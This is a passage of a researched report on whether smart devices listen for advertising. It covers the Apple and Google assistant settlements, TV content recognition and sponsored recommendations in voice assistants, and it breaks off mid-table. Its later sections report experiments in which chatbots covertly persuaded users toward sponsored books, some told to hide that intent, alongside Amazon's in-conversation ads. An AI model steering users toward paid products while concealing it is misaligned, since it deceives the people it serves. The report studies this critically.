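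The FTC finalized the settlements in August. CMG did not admit wrongdoing, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), and said it had relied on marketing materials from an outside supplier. The FTC issues such a complaint when it has "reason to believe" a company broke the law, so its account is the conclusion of an investigation, not a court verdict.

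In 2023, CMG's website described device listening in detail and offered it as a paid service. Readers could reasonably have taken this as an admission, since the company seemed to have no reason to make itself look bad. But CMG did have a reason to exaggerate, because it wanted small businesses to think they were buying something better than an email list. *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements*, written by a lawyer for Advertising Law Updates, blames part of the wider belief on two decades of technology companies marketing themselves as all-knowing to sell advertising.

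The case removes what looked like the best documentary evidence that devices listen in order to target ads. It reveals little about other companies, because the FTC was investigating whether CMG had lied about its service, not whether Amazon or Google uses conversations for advertising. It does show that businesses will pay to target ads using people's conversations if they think they can.

### What Apple and Google settled

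Two large settlements have also encouraged the belief. In 2019 a whistleblower described how contractors reviewing recordings from Apple's Siri regularly heard private conversations that it had picked up by mistake. Even the sound of a zip could trigger it, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?*. Apple halted the reviews within a week of the report, and later apologised and promised to ask permission before people listened to recordings.

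Users sued Apple that August. Their first complaint was mainly that Apple had not told them what it was doing, and a court dismissed it in February 2021 for lack of detail about the recordings. MacRumors (2025) reports that they added the claim about targeted advertising in a new version that September, and that there has been no evidence that Apple gave Siri recordings to advertisers.

Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action lawsuit over alleged spying through Siri, and a judge approved the settlement in 2025. Apple denied wrongdoing and told Fox Business that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles (*Apple to pay $95 million in Siri spying lawsuit*). It also agreed to delete recordings made before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*.

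The case against Google was similar. Users alleged that Google Assistant had recorded them when nobody had said "Hey Google", and that contractors had received some of the recordings. They also objected to advertisements that they said had followed these recordings, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). Google denied wrongdoing and settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a trial.

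A judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million Assistant privacy settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). Most can expect between $2 and $56, depending on whether they bought a Google device or only had their conversations recorded. Before the settlement, the court had let device buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but refused to let users do so over the accidental recordings themselves.

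Neither company admitted anything about advertising, and neither case reached a trial that could have tested the claim. Apple's $95 million settlement is not evidence of why someone saw an advertisement for rackets, although a post on a Fordham University privacy blog called it "a little vindication" for people who get advertisements after conversations. The settlement does vindicate people who said that strangers might hear recordings they never meant to make, since Apple changed its practices in response to that concern.

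### Is the interest imagined or misplaced?

Much of what believers suspect is true. Companies will pay to learn what people are about to buy. Amazon has used people's requests to Alexa to choose advertisements, and smart speakers send their makers snatches of conversation that nobody meant to share. But the claim that devices routinely monitor ordinary conversation for advertisers lacks evidence. The app tests and the measurements of smart speakers count against it, and the one company known to have advertised such a service was apparently selling email addresses.

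For most believers, then, this is a misplaced interest. A company is using information about them to sell them things, but it probably isn't listening to them, and it often isn't the company they suspect. Some people in the survey by Segijn and colleagues blamed Google or Facebook, while others blamed only "an algorithm" or artificial intelligence. Data brokers like those behind CMG's lists are much harder to suspect, because most people have never knowingly dealt with one.

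When a person sees an advertisement by pure chance but decides that her phone chose it after hearing her, her belief is an imagined interest. She cannot tell from one advertisement whether she has made this mistake or the other one.

The evidence doesn't rule out a small or well-hidden scheme, particularly one that turns speech into text on the device. The main test of apps is eight years old, and a company that wanted to avoid detection would not upload sound. But searches, purchases, priming and chance already explain fairly well why ads seem to match conversations.

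The young Canadian who avoids discussing medical topics near a phone may be giving up useful conversations for little protection. If that person later looks up the symptoms on the same phone, any advertisement that follows is far more likely to come from the search than from the talk with their parents.

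## What do people believe about televisions, cameras and appliances that do not speak?

Someone who avoids private conversations near a phone may not worry about the television or the refrigerator. These appliances could be easier to judge than a smart speaker because they have no friendly voice to distract people from the company behind them, or harder because nothing about them brings a company to mind. Researchers have mostly asked about beliefs one device at a time, but their results suggest that a voice matters less than whether people can imagine why anyone would want the data.

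### What Americans expected of smart televisions

*What Can't Data Be Used For?* (Malkin, Bernd and colleagues, 2018) reports a November 2016 survey of 591 American internet users, 61% of whom owned a smart television. Each person read about one feature, such as voice commands or personal recommendations.

The survey asked most respondents whether they expected the television's data to be used for other purposes if it was sent outside the device. Overall, 37% said yes, 40% said no and 22% were unsure, but the answers depended heavily on the feature. A large majority expected companies to reuse their viewing history, but only 28% expected this of photos that the television took to recognise people or notice them entering the room.

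People most readily understood why someone would want their viewing history, even though collecting it requires no microphone or camera. They already knew about recommendations from other services, and it is easier to guess who would pay to know what people watch than who would want photos of a living room.

More people recognised an interest when a question described it, as with Spotify's role in playing a song. Of those asked, 61% thought companies were likely to combine the television's data with data from respondents' phones and computers to build a detailed profile.

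Some people relied on laws that did not exist. Of the 486 respondents whose answers the researchers could classify, 35% believed that strong legal protections limited what television makers could share. In this group, 44% expected no reuse of their data, compared with 31% of the others. The survey can't show that the belief about the law came before the expectation.

### Trust in the maker

People who filled their homes with connected devices tended to know that companies collected data but not to mind. In *End User Security & Privacy Concerns with Smart Homes*, Zeng, Mare and Roesner (2017) interviewed 15 of them. Eight named companies as possible adversaries but were not concerned about them, and only one was concerned. "They're just trying to gather data for advertising purposes, whatever floats their boat," said one participant, who recognized the advertising interest but considered it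 harmless.

In *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues, 2018), 10 of 11 device owners did not mind manufacturers collecting and analysing their data, mainly because they expected better products in return. Six did not mind advertisers having it either. All 11 objected to their internet provider having it, because they saw no benefit to themselves.

These owners chose familiar brands and assumed that the companies protected their data, but did nothing to check. One said, "I assume the hubs are doing some magic." They extended this trust to lighting and appliance companies that had little experience with internet-connected products. They also judged manufacturers and advertisers separately, although Zheng and colleagues point out that one company can be both. An owner who is willing to share her data with a manufacturer but not with an advertiser may therefore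 have already shared it with an advertiser.

The television survey found much less acceptance, with 77% of people considering it unacceptable for even the hardware's manufacturer to have the data. The interviewees were mostly affluent enthusiasts thinking about products they had chosen, while many survey participants were judging a television that might photograph them. The interviews are therefore better evidence about early adopters than about people who buy a smart television because the shop sells few others.

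Several owners also doubted that devices without cameras or microphones could reveal anything private. One said there was "nothing that a thermostat knows except what temperature our house is". But researchers have used data from such devices to infer when people are at home and when they sleep. Another participant made similar inferences whenever she checked on her family from her phone. If the lamp by her husband's chair was on, she concluded that he was sitting there reading, which a company with the same data could also guess.

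### Which uses people accept

The largest of these surveys asked what people would accept, rather than what they thought was happening. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) covered 3,840 information flows, made by combining eight kinds of device with different recipients, types of information and conditions. The 1,731 American adults who gave usable answers each rated 82 flows involving one device and one type of information. For example, someone might judge whether a refrigerator should send its owner's eating habits to its manufacturer if the owner had agreed.

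Ratings ran from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The table gives the lowest and highest averages for five conditions, depending on who received the information:

| Condition | Range of average ratings |
|---|---|
| The owner has given consent | 0.58 to 1.38 |
| There is an emergency | −0.33 to 0.86 |
| The owner is notified | −0.82 to 0.40 |
| The recipient stores the information indefinitely | −1.53 to −0.87 |
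| The recipient uses the information for advertising | −1.51 to −1.24 |

Consent was the only condition under which people, on average, accepted sharing data with every recipient. They found sharing less acceptable when it was for advertising than when the question gave no condition, and the promise of a price discount seldom made a significant difference. This is a problem for companies that defend advertising on appliances as a way to keep prices down.

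The type of device affected people's ratings less than the condition did. Refrigerators and security cameras received the lowest average ratings, and power meters and fitness trackers received the highest. The voice assistant fell between these groups, so people did not single out the device that speaks. Apthorpe and colleagues suggest that people had grown used to connected fitness trackers but not to connected refrigerators.

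Consent in this survey was also simpler than it usually is. People read that the owner had agreed, and could picture someone who understood what they were agreeing to. On a real television, "consent" may mean that somebody pressed a button during set-up to watch a film.

### Errors in both directions

Al-Ameen, Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Look into User's Privacy Perceptions and Data Practices of IoT Devices*, compared people's beliefs about data collection with companies' privacy policies. They showed 42 people in Utah, mostly young adults, four devices each from a set of 28 and asked what information they thought each device collected. In the table, "missed" means people thought a device did not collect information that its policy listed as collected, and "imagined" means the reverse.

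| Information | Smart-home devices: missed | Smart-home devices: imagined | Entertainment devices: missed | Entertainment devices: imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, such as name and date of birth | 15% | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Contact details | 19% | 17% | 46% | 0% |
| Financial | 6% | 40% | 21% | 16% |
| Location | 16% | 18% | 37% | 0% |
| Audio and video | 14% | 16% | 28% | 26% |
| How people use the device | 30% | 10% | 31% | 0% |

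The entertainment devices, which included a Roku player and an Apple TV, all collected that information according to their policies. Nobody could wrongly believe that they did, so the zeros do not show that people judged these devices carefully. For smart-home devices, people were more likely to believe wrongly that a device collected financial information than to miss that it did. They more often missed that a device collected usage data, which sounds dull but can reveal a household's routine.

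People could also be too suspicious about storage. For smart-home devices, 58% of the answers wrongly said that the company kept information forever. For connected toys, 83% wrongly said that it did not. A campaign that simply told people to worry more would have corrected some of these beliefs and made others worse.

The smart-home group included both speakers and silent devices, such as a coffee maker and a thermostat, so its results cannot isolate the effect of a voice. A privacy policy shows what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than its device does, so someone who "missed" the collection of audio might have been right about what the device did.

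When people use devices together, they may also overlook some of the parties involved. Windl, Schlegel and Mayer (2024), in *Exploring Users' Mental Models and Privacy Concerns During Interconnected Interactions*, asked 120 people about situations such as streaming a film from a phone to a television. The researchers rated only about 12% as fully understanding the risks and naming at least two of the parties involved. The most common rating, given to 38%, was for describing a sensible risk but naming only one party.

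Participants were more worried when two devices were involved than when only one was. Those who understood little were about as worried as those who understood a lot. Participants worried least about lights and thermostats, much as the owners Zheng and colleagues interviewed did.

### How a television recognises what is on the screen

Televisions show how much a silent device can learn. Most people know that Netflix records what they watch on Netflix. Fewer may realise that the television can recognise a DVD. It does so through automatic content recognition (ACR), which generally works like this:

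1. The television's software samples the picture or sound. Lon.TV's *Texas Files Suit Against Smart TV Makers Over Spying Features* describes several samples a second. Texas has alleged that the software can capture the screen every 500 milliseconds, according to TechSpot, which would be 7,200 times an hour.
2. The software reduces each sample to a fingerprint, a short code that comes out nearly the same whenever the same scene appears.
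3. The television sends the fingerprints to a server, along with something that identifies the set.
4. The server looks for them in a library of fingerprints made from known programmes, films and advertisements. A run of matches reveals what is playing, and at which point.
5. The company adds the match to a record of what the household watches. It can use the record to recommend programmes, choose advertisements or tell advertisers who saw them.

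Because the samples come from the screen, a television can collect them regardless of where the picture comes from. Texas alleges that Sony monitored viewing on streaming apps, cable, game consoles and Blu-ray players (MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy*). An owner who never opens the television's own apps could still be sending data to its maker.

Reports about ACR often use the word "screenshots", which can suggest that someone at the company is looking at the screen. Rijo (2026), in *One LG TV mapped 38 devices on the network*, reports that one set's fingerprints came to 4 gigabytes a month. That is about as much data as an hour or two of high-definition streaming, so the set can't have been sending a full copy of everything it showed. The fingerprints were enough to identify programmes, and they fed a dataset that advertisers already use to buy space.

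The same television also mapped 38 other devices on its network. People in the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues were unusually willing to let devices in a home share information with one another, but much less willing to let a device share that information with its maker. A television that detects the other devices in a house could do both.

### What investigators and courts have found

Television makers have used automatic content recognition (ACR) for years. In February 2017, the FTC settled with Vizio for $1.5 million over collecting viewing data without consent. Slides from a later event at the FTC describe an investigation of televisions from LG, Samsung, Vizio, Sony and TCL, which found that all five brands used ACR. Owners could limit the collection, but their televisions then worked less well.

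The company collecting a television's viewing data may not be the one whose name is on the set. Techdirt's *'Smart' TVs Remain The Poster Child For Dismal Privacy* (2018) relays a New York Times report that software from a company called Samba TV collected viewing data from 13.5 million American televisions. The software came preinstalled, with a description that promised recommendations and "exclusive content". Owners who trusted the television's brand had no particular reason to think about Samba.

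Turning ACR off may not end the tracking. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reports on one recent test, and RTINGS, which reviews televisions, calls the tracking hard to stop in *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*. Finding the settings is also a problem. Consumer Reports had 16 volunteers look for privacy settings in images of their television's menus and found that people may not know which settings exist or what their sets collect.

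In December 2025 Texas sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL over automatic content recognition (ACR). The state claims that the companies turned ACR on by default or used confusing set-up screens to steer people into accepting it, according to SlashGear's *Texas Sues Major Smart TV Companies Over Spying Software Claims*. Lon.TV reports that Texas won an early order requiring Hisense to turn ACR off for people in the state.

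Samsung reached an agreement with Texas on 26 February 2026. The agreement ended the state's lawsuit, and Samsung promised to stop collecting ACR data without people's informed consent and to add clear consent screens (Bloomberg Government's *Samsung Updates Privacy Notice to End Paxton TV Spying Lawsuit* (2026)). The agreement covers only Samsung and did not decide whether the allegations were true. Zuberi (2026), in *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*, describes the promise as applying to consumers in Texas, so owners of the same model in other states may not have the same protection.

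People who said in the 2016 survey that companies would reuse their viewing history were broadly right, though few would have guessed how. The survey described a television that analyzed viewing habits to recommend shows. It included no question about whether the set could also identify what came from a cable box or game console, and otherwise well-informed owners are most likely to be wrong about that.

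### Who watches through a doorbell camera

Owners know that a camera records video, but it is harder for them to know who else can see it. In May 2023, the month of the Alexa case over children's recordings, the FTC also brought a case against Ring, Amazon's camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used the videos to train its software without proper consent. It also alleged that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, and Amazon denied breaking the law.

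A customer who worried only about burglars and hackers would have overlooked the company's own staff, and a stronger password would not have kept them out. Hackers were a danger too, since the FTC also accused Ring of failing to stop them from taking over cameras.

The disputes of early 2026 concerned neighbours and the police. During the Super Bowl that February, Ring advertised Search Party, which uses AI to look for lost dogs in video from a neighbourhood's outdoor cameras. The feature was on by default, but owners could decide whether to share a matching video. Critics said the system could one day look for people. Within days, Ring and Flock Safety, which sells number-plate cameras to police forces, cancelled a partnership that would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for video.

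Ring's partnership with Flock had not started, so people who believed that Ring was already sending Flock video through it were wrong about whom the cameras served. If Search Party was on, a camera could also be searching for a neighbor's lost dog, so owners who thought it worked only for their own household were overlooking someone else it served. Many people would gladly help, but they couldn't have known about the feature when they bought the camera, because Ring added it later.

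### How an update can change whom a device serves

A connected appliance may come to serve different people after it is sold, because its maker can replace its software. In autumn 2025 Samsung began testing advertisements in the United States on some of its Family Hub refrigerators, which have a large screen in the door. The advertisements arrived in a software update and appeared when the screen was idle. Someone who had bought one of these refrigerators a year earlier and believed its screen was there for recipes and family photos would have been right until the update.

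Surveys that compare beliefs with practice on a single day cannot distinguish this owner from one who never understood the product. Better information in the shop might have helped the owner who never understood it, but this owner needed to hear about the change when it happened.

An update can also reveal hardware that a device already had. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google failed to tell buyers about a microphone in its Nest Secure alarm hub. Many owners learned of it in 2019, when Google announced that they would be able to use its voice assistant on the hub, which until then had not listened to speech.

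Updates can also benefit the owner. Samsung agreed to use one to put the new consent screens on its televisions. The owner of a connected device relies on what the company will want in future, which nobody can learn by inspecting the device. A good reputation is some evidence, but the enthusiasts who trusted familiar brands were using reputation to predict decisions the companies had not yet made.

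Disconnecting an appliance from the internet prevents most such changes, but it also stops security fixes and any features that need a connection. Disconnecting may not work for a device that plugs into another one. According to Techdirt's *smart tv* page, which quotes an Ars Technica report, some LG computer monitors have installed an app on the computers connected to them since at least 2024, and some brought pop-up ads for McAfee's security software. The app arrived through Windows Update, which people rely on to keep their computers safe.

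## Can people tell when an assistant's advice serves an advertiser or its maker?

Someone who sees a pop-up ad for McAfee's software on a monitor knows that somebody is trying to sell it. A voice assistant's recommendation is harder to judge because the assistant gives paid and unpaid advice in the same voice and may use the same words for both. Even a listener who knows exactly where her data goes may have no idea why the assistant named a particular brand.

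### How an assistant can favour someone

Suppose a customer asks a smart speaker for dishwasher tablets. A shop's website would show her dozens of packets with prices and reviews, but the speaker may name only one or two, because few people want to listen to a long list. She can't consider products it doesn't mention, so whoever decides what it mentions first has a lot of influence over what she buys.

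The company behind the assistant can use this influence to make its own shop the default supplier, so that orders go there unless the customer names another shop. It can have the assistant suggest a sponsor's dishwasher tablets before cheaper ones, or mention them when she only asked why her glasses look cloudy. If the assistant also completes the purchase, she may never see the page where she would have compared prices.

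People who use Fire TV, Amazon's television system, choose Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+, according to Rijo (2026). This may be because Alexa+ interprets requests better or because people have stopped looking at the alternatives. In either case, the top result becomes more valuable to anyone who can pay for that position.

### What Alexa+ sells in conversation

In August 2025 Amazon began placing sponsored products in shopping conversations with Alexa+, at first only on the Echo Show. Customers who asked for recommendations would get "a mix of organic and sponsored options" (Amazon Ads, *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI*, 2025). "Organic" means that nobody paid for the suggestion. In April 2026 Amazon extended this to entertainment, so Echo Show owners who ask for something to watch may now see sponsored films and programmes, which they can rent or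 buy by voice (Amazon Ads, *Prime Video Sponsored Tiles ads now available on Alexa+*, 2026).

By June 2026, Amazon was also offering Conversational Ads, which put a brand's message into the dialogue and come in an audio version. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras" and a sponsored camera appears among the results. Amazon does not explain there how someone who only hears an ad would recognise it as one.

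Later that month Amazon introduced Agentic Ads, which let people buy what an advertisement offers without leaving the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer who asks for dinner ideas on a Friday night, sees an advertisement for Papa Johns on her Echo Show and starts an order. Alexa uses past conversations to suggest her favourite toppings, then places the order. This saves her time and helps Papa Johns close the sale. Customers can also buy concert tickets this way, choosing their seats by voice.

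Amazon automatically enrols companies in Conversational Ads if they already run sponsored campaigns. A tablet maker that bought advertising on Amazon's website may therefore become a principal in a conversation in somebody's kitchen without knowing the conversation took place.

Alexa can also book restaurant tables. Kojima (2026) reported in November, in *Amazonが生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始*, that Alexa+ in Japan works with the restaurant guide Tabelog, the delivery services Uber Eats and Demae-can, and the ticket seller Ticket Pia. A partnership can steer customers even if the partner pays nothing for a recommendation, since someone who asks for a restaurant will probably hear about places that the partner lists.

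Some of the new features help customers spend less. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026), Amazon now shows up to a year of a product's price history, and shoppers can set a price alert in the app, get a notification on an Echo when the price drops and tell Alexa to buy. In November 2026, Amazon also began letting invited US customers shop by text message. Rijo's *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now* (2026) reports that Amazon has not said whether the replies will contain advertisements.

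### What Gemini for Home leaves out

Google's speakers do much less selling. *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, Google's help page, describes features such as music, smart-home controls and shopping lists, but no purchases, bookings or advertising. One suggested command sets a reminder to make a brunch reservation, which the owner must then make herself. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, people can shop with Gemini only in its phone app, on its website and in the Chrome browser.

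Anish Kattukaran (2025), the chief product officer for Google Home, said that Gemini for Home would work with the same outside services as Google Assistant, including smart-home devices and the main music, video and radio services. A person who asks for a song may therefore still hear it from the service the household has set as its default.

Google also presents its speakers as helpful to someone "considering a big new purchase", and advice can carry a commercial interest even without a sale. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some Google smart displays are getting a "Sources" option that lists the websites behind an answer. Some product review websites earn commission when readers buy through their links, and Android Authority, which published Keverenge's article, discloses that it may earn such commission. An assistant that relies on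 these sites could favor the same products even if nobody has paid Google.

Google could add advertising later. In December 2025 a Google vice president denied a report that the Gemini app would show advertisements in 2026, saying there were "no current plans" for them (9to5Google's *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads* (2025)). The denial concerned the app, and Google has since invited companies to build "monetizable, proactive services" for its home products (Google's *What's new* (2026)). Such services might earn money from subscriptions, so the invitation is weak evidence that advertisements are coming.

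### One request for dishwasher tablets

A customer might have one of two assistants in her kitchen. The loyal one recommends whichever well-reviewed tablets cost least per wash. The other, sponsored by Brand A, recommends Brand A's tablets whenever they cost at most five cents more per wash than the cheapest.

| | Brand A, per wash | Brand B, per wash | Loyal assistant recommends | Sponsored assistant recommends |
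|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 18 cents | 21 cents | Brand A | Brand A |
| Second week | 22 cents | 19 cents | Brand B | Brand A |

In the first week, either assistant would tell her that Brand A has good reviews and costs 18 cents a wash. This is true, and Brand A's tablets are the better buy, but she can't tell from the answer whether her assistant is loyal to her, because her interest and Brand A's coincide that week. If she thought there was a 50% chance that her assistant had a sponsor, she should still think so.

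In the second week the assistants give different advice, but she has only one of them. The sponsored assistant can truthfully tell her that Brand A has good reviews and costs 22 cents. Unless she looks up Brand B, the advice sounds as helpful as it did the week before.

She could learn more by asking each week for the cheapest well-reviewed tablets, writing down the answer and checking the prices herself. Only the weeks when another brand was cheaper would help her tell a loyal assistant from a sponsored one. In those weeks, a loyal assistant might still sometimes name Brand A, for example because its price data was out of date. Suppose a loyal assistant named Brand A in 20% of those weeks and a sponsored one in 80%, independently each time. Over six such weeks, the chance of hearing "Brand A" at least four times would be about 2% with the loyal assistant and 90% with the sponsored one.

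Even a clear pattern would not establish the reason, since the assistant might recommend Brand A because she had bought it before. A researcher could rule this out by using new accounts with no purchase history, then check whether the recommendation changes when Brand A stops advertising and prices stay the same. Few customers can do that, so one who hears about an expensive brand twice and decides that it must have paid Amazon may be wrong.

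### Do people notice?

Researchers who build their own assistants know which answers contain advertisements, so they can measure how many people notice. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot based on ChatGPT. One version had no advertisements, another worked products into its answers, and a third did the same but disclosed the advertising. The system inferred a person's interests from the conversation and picked a product to match the topic. Someone planning a trip might hear about a particular travel company.

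Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no advertisements. Participants generally noticed the product mentions but did not necessarily think of them as advertising. They rated answers with undisclosed advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers without advertisements. With the disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several instead asked the chatbot about its advertising. Asking is natural in a conversation, but it means relying on an assistant that serves the advertiser.

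*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each person used a search page or a chatbot to choose a real book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five leading language models, and the results were similar for all five.

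| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

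The detection score is the share of books a person identified as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged over everyone in the group. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

Listing sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, this effect was visible across hundreds of people, but not in any single choice. If persuasion put nobody off, about a third of the people who chose a sponsored book in the 61.2% group would have done so anyway.

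Most people did not notice the persuasion. In the group with undisguised but unlabelled persuasion, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80.1% of the books they identified. People who suspected the search page were right that it was promoting books, but they were right about only 24.4% of the books they identified, little better than guessing. Every version of the experiment promoted something, so it could not measure how often people suspect an assistant that has no sponsor.

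Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions roughly halved its gain over chance but also made people much less likely to detect them. A company that wanted to protect its reputation might accept fewer sales in return for fewer complaints.

### Does telling people help?

In the book experiments, the warning and labels improved detection, but sponsored choices fell by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Based on the groups' margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. The labels may have influenced choices, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

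Salvi and colleagues also found signs that people had not fully taken in the labels. People first chose whether to keep their book or take a dollar, then chose again after learning which books had sponsors. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels throughout. People in that group who had taken in the labels should have had less reason to change their minds, because they already knew which books had sponsors.

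Disclosure may work better when it tells people what the chatbot is trying to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a UK experiment from July 2026 in which a chatbot tried to change people's opinions. One version of the disclosure told people only that they were dealing with AI. Another told them that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and this made it less persuasive.

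The results may differ because disclosure affects opinions and purchases differently. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side has a reason to discount its arguments, but someone who learns that a book is sponsored can still want to read it. The labels in the book experiments were about as plain as a company is likely to make them, so a vaguer notice would probably have less effect.

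### From the screen to the speaker

All three studies used text on a screen, where a label can stay beside a book for as long as someone is looking at it. A smart speaker says "sponsored" in about a second, and a person rinsing plates may miss it. Listeners also can't reread the answer to see which product it described most favorably. If an advertisement uses Alexa's ordinary voice, they don't have a change of voice to alert them, and most people in the survey by Major and colleagues mistook even a fake system message for a real one.

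The order of suggestions could matter more when they are spoken. In the book experiments, people could swipe through the other suggestions, which may be why listing sponsored books first had so little effect. A smart speaker that offers one product and waits for a yes or no makes the alternatives harder to reach. But spoken requests for household goods are often short, which gives a chatbot less opportunity to persuade anyone.

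People are probably no better at detecting sponsorship by ear than on a screen, but the percentages from these experiments should not be applied to speakers. The Echo Show falls in between, because its owners can see the products while they talk. A useful test would give people the same sponsored suggestions on an Echo Show and on a speaker without a screen, then ask both groups who had paid for them.

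### What people learn by using an assistant

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 US adults who used general AI assistants such as ChatGPT. People who used Anthropic's Claude or ChatGPT were more likely than non-users to rank it among their three most trusted assistants. For Claude, 76% of users did so, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT, 54% of non-users did so, and the share among users was 24 points higher.

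Zou, who works for Profound, concludes that the less famous assistants have to earn trust through use, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini also benefit from their makers' reputations. But the survey measured trust at only one point in time. People may choose an assistant because they already trust it, and those who come to distrust one may stop using it, which would produce the same gap. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot separate these explanations. The survey covered eight assistants, but not Alexa.

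If using an assistant does build trust, it may mostly build trust in the assistant's competence, since Brand A's tablets would arrive and clean the dishes whichever assistant people used. The participants who rated undisclosed advertising as more helpful than ordinary answers had also used the chatbot, and that experience misled them about whose interest the answers served.

Many users also learned little from experience about the companies' interests. About 60% of respondents in Zou's survey did not know whether their assistant trained on their conversations, although more than 80% said they were concerned about how companies used those conversations. Respondents who knew had taken more protective measures, such as deleting their history, and knowing was a stronger predictor of these measures than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

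### The case for sponsored suggestions

Amazon argues that advertising helps shoppers find products "that best serve their needs", and that advertisers are more likely to be useful to a customer who describes what she wants. This is plausible. Someone who often plays Beck's songs may be glad to hear about a concert, and a new brand of dishwasher tablets may be better than the one a shopper buys out of habit.

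Amazon Ads also reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one of its conversational prompts keep talking about the brand, and that adding prompts to one type of advertisement raises conversions by 6%. These figures are evidence for advertisers that the prompts work, but they don't show whether shoppers buy more because the prompts answer their questions or because the prompts are persuasive.

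Google makes a similar case for new advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational search service. Its Gemini model adds an explanation of the product beside the advertiser's message, under a "Sponsored" label. Google calls the explanation independent, although it earns money from the advertisement. Google says 75% of people report making faster, more confident decisions with AI Mode, but that figure covers the whole search service, and people can be confident about poor decisions.

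The book experiments offer some support for the vendors. People whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and most of those who had kept a book still wanted it after learning about the sponsors. But the researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor might pay to promote a product that people would otherwise pass over, or a good product that few people know.

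From people's choices between hypothetical subscriptions, Zou estimated that they would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers, compared with $2.97 to keep their conversations from being used for training and $11.20 to avoid human review. People may overstate what they would pay, and those who dislike the word "sponsored" may still like the suggestions, as Tang's participants did before they knew the suggestions were sponsored. Amazon could provide better evidence by publishing how often Alexa+ would have recommended the same product if nobody had paid.

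## Does revealing what a device does change beliefs about whom it serves?

Even if Amazon published those figures, customers might ignore them or draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers have tested how people respond to reading an explanation of a voice assistant, seeing a report of the data leaving their own home, or living with such a report on display for six weeks. Most of the studies measured how much people trusted the device or how worried they were. People can easily feel better about a device while understanding it less, but few studies measured whether participants had become better at predicting what the device does.

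### How to score a prediction

A prediction test measures whether people know what a device will do. It has four steps:

1. Researchers choose behaviours they can measure, including some that people suspect but that don't happen.
2. Before seeing any results, each person states how likely each behaviour is.
3. The researchers measure what the device does.
4. They score the gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes.

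To test an explanation, researchers would give it to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' scores. They would also need to ask about behaviours the explanation doesn't mention, because otherwise people might score well only by remembering what they had read.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts that works equally well here. In the version now common for yes-or-no questions, the score is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome:

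Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)²

Here n is the number of behaviours, p is the stated probability of each, and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (The original version counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its worst score is 2.)

Squaring the gaps rewards people for reporting what they believe. Brier noted that forecasters could not beat the system by claiming unjustified certainty. If an owner correctly believes that a behaviour is 70% likely, saying 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 100% would raise her expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

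The table scores two invented owners, one trusting and one suspicious, on five behaviours in an invented home:

| Behaviour | Happens? | Trusting owner | Squared gap | Suspicious owner | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
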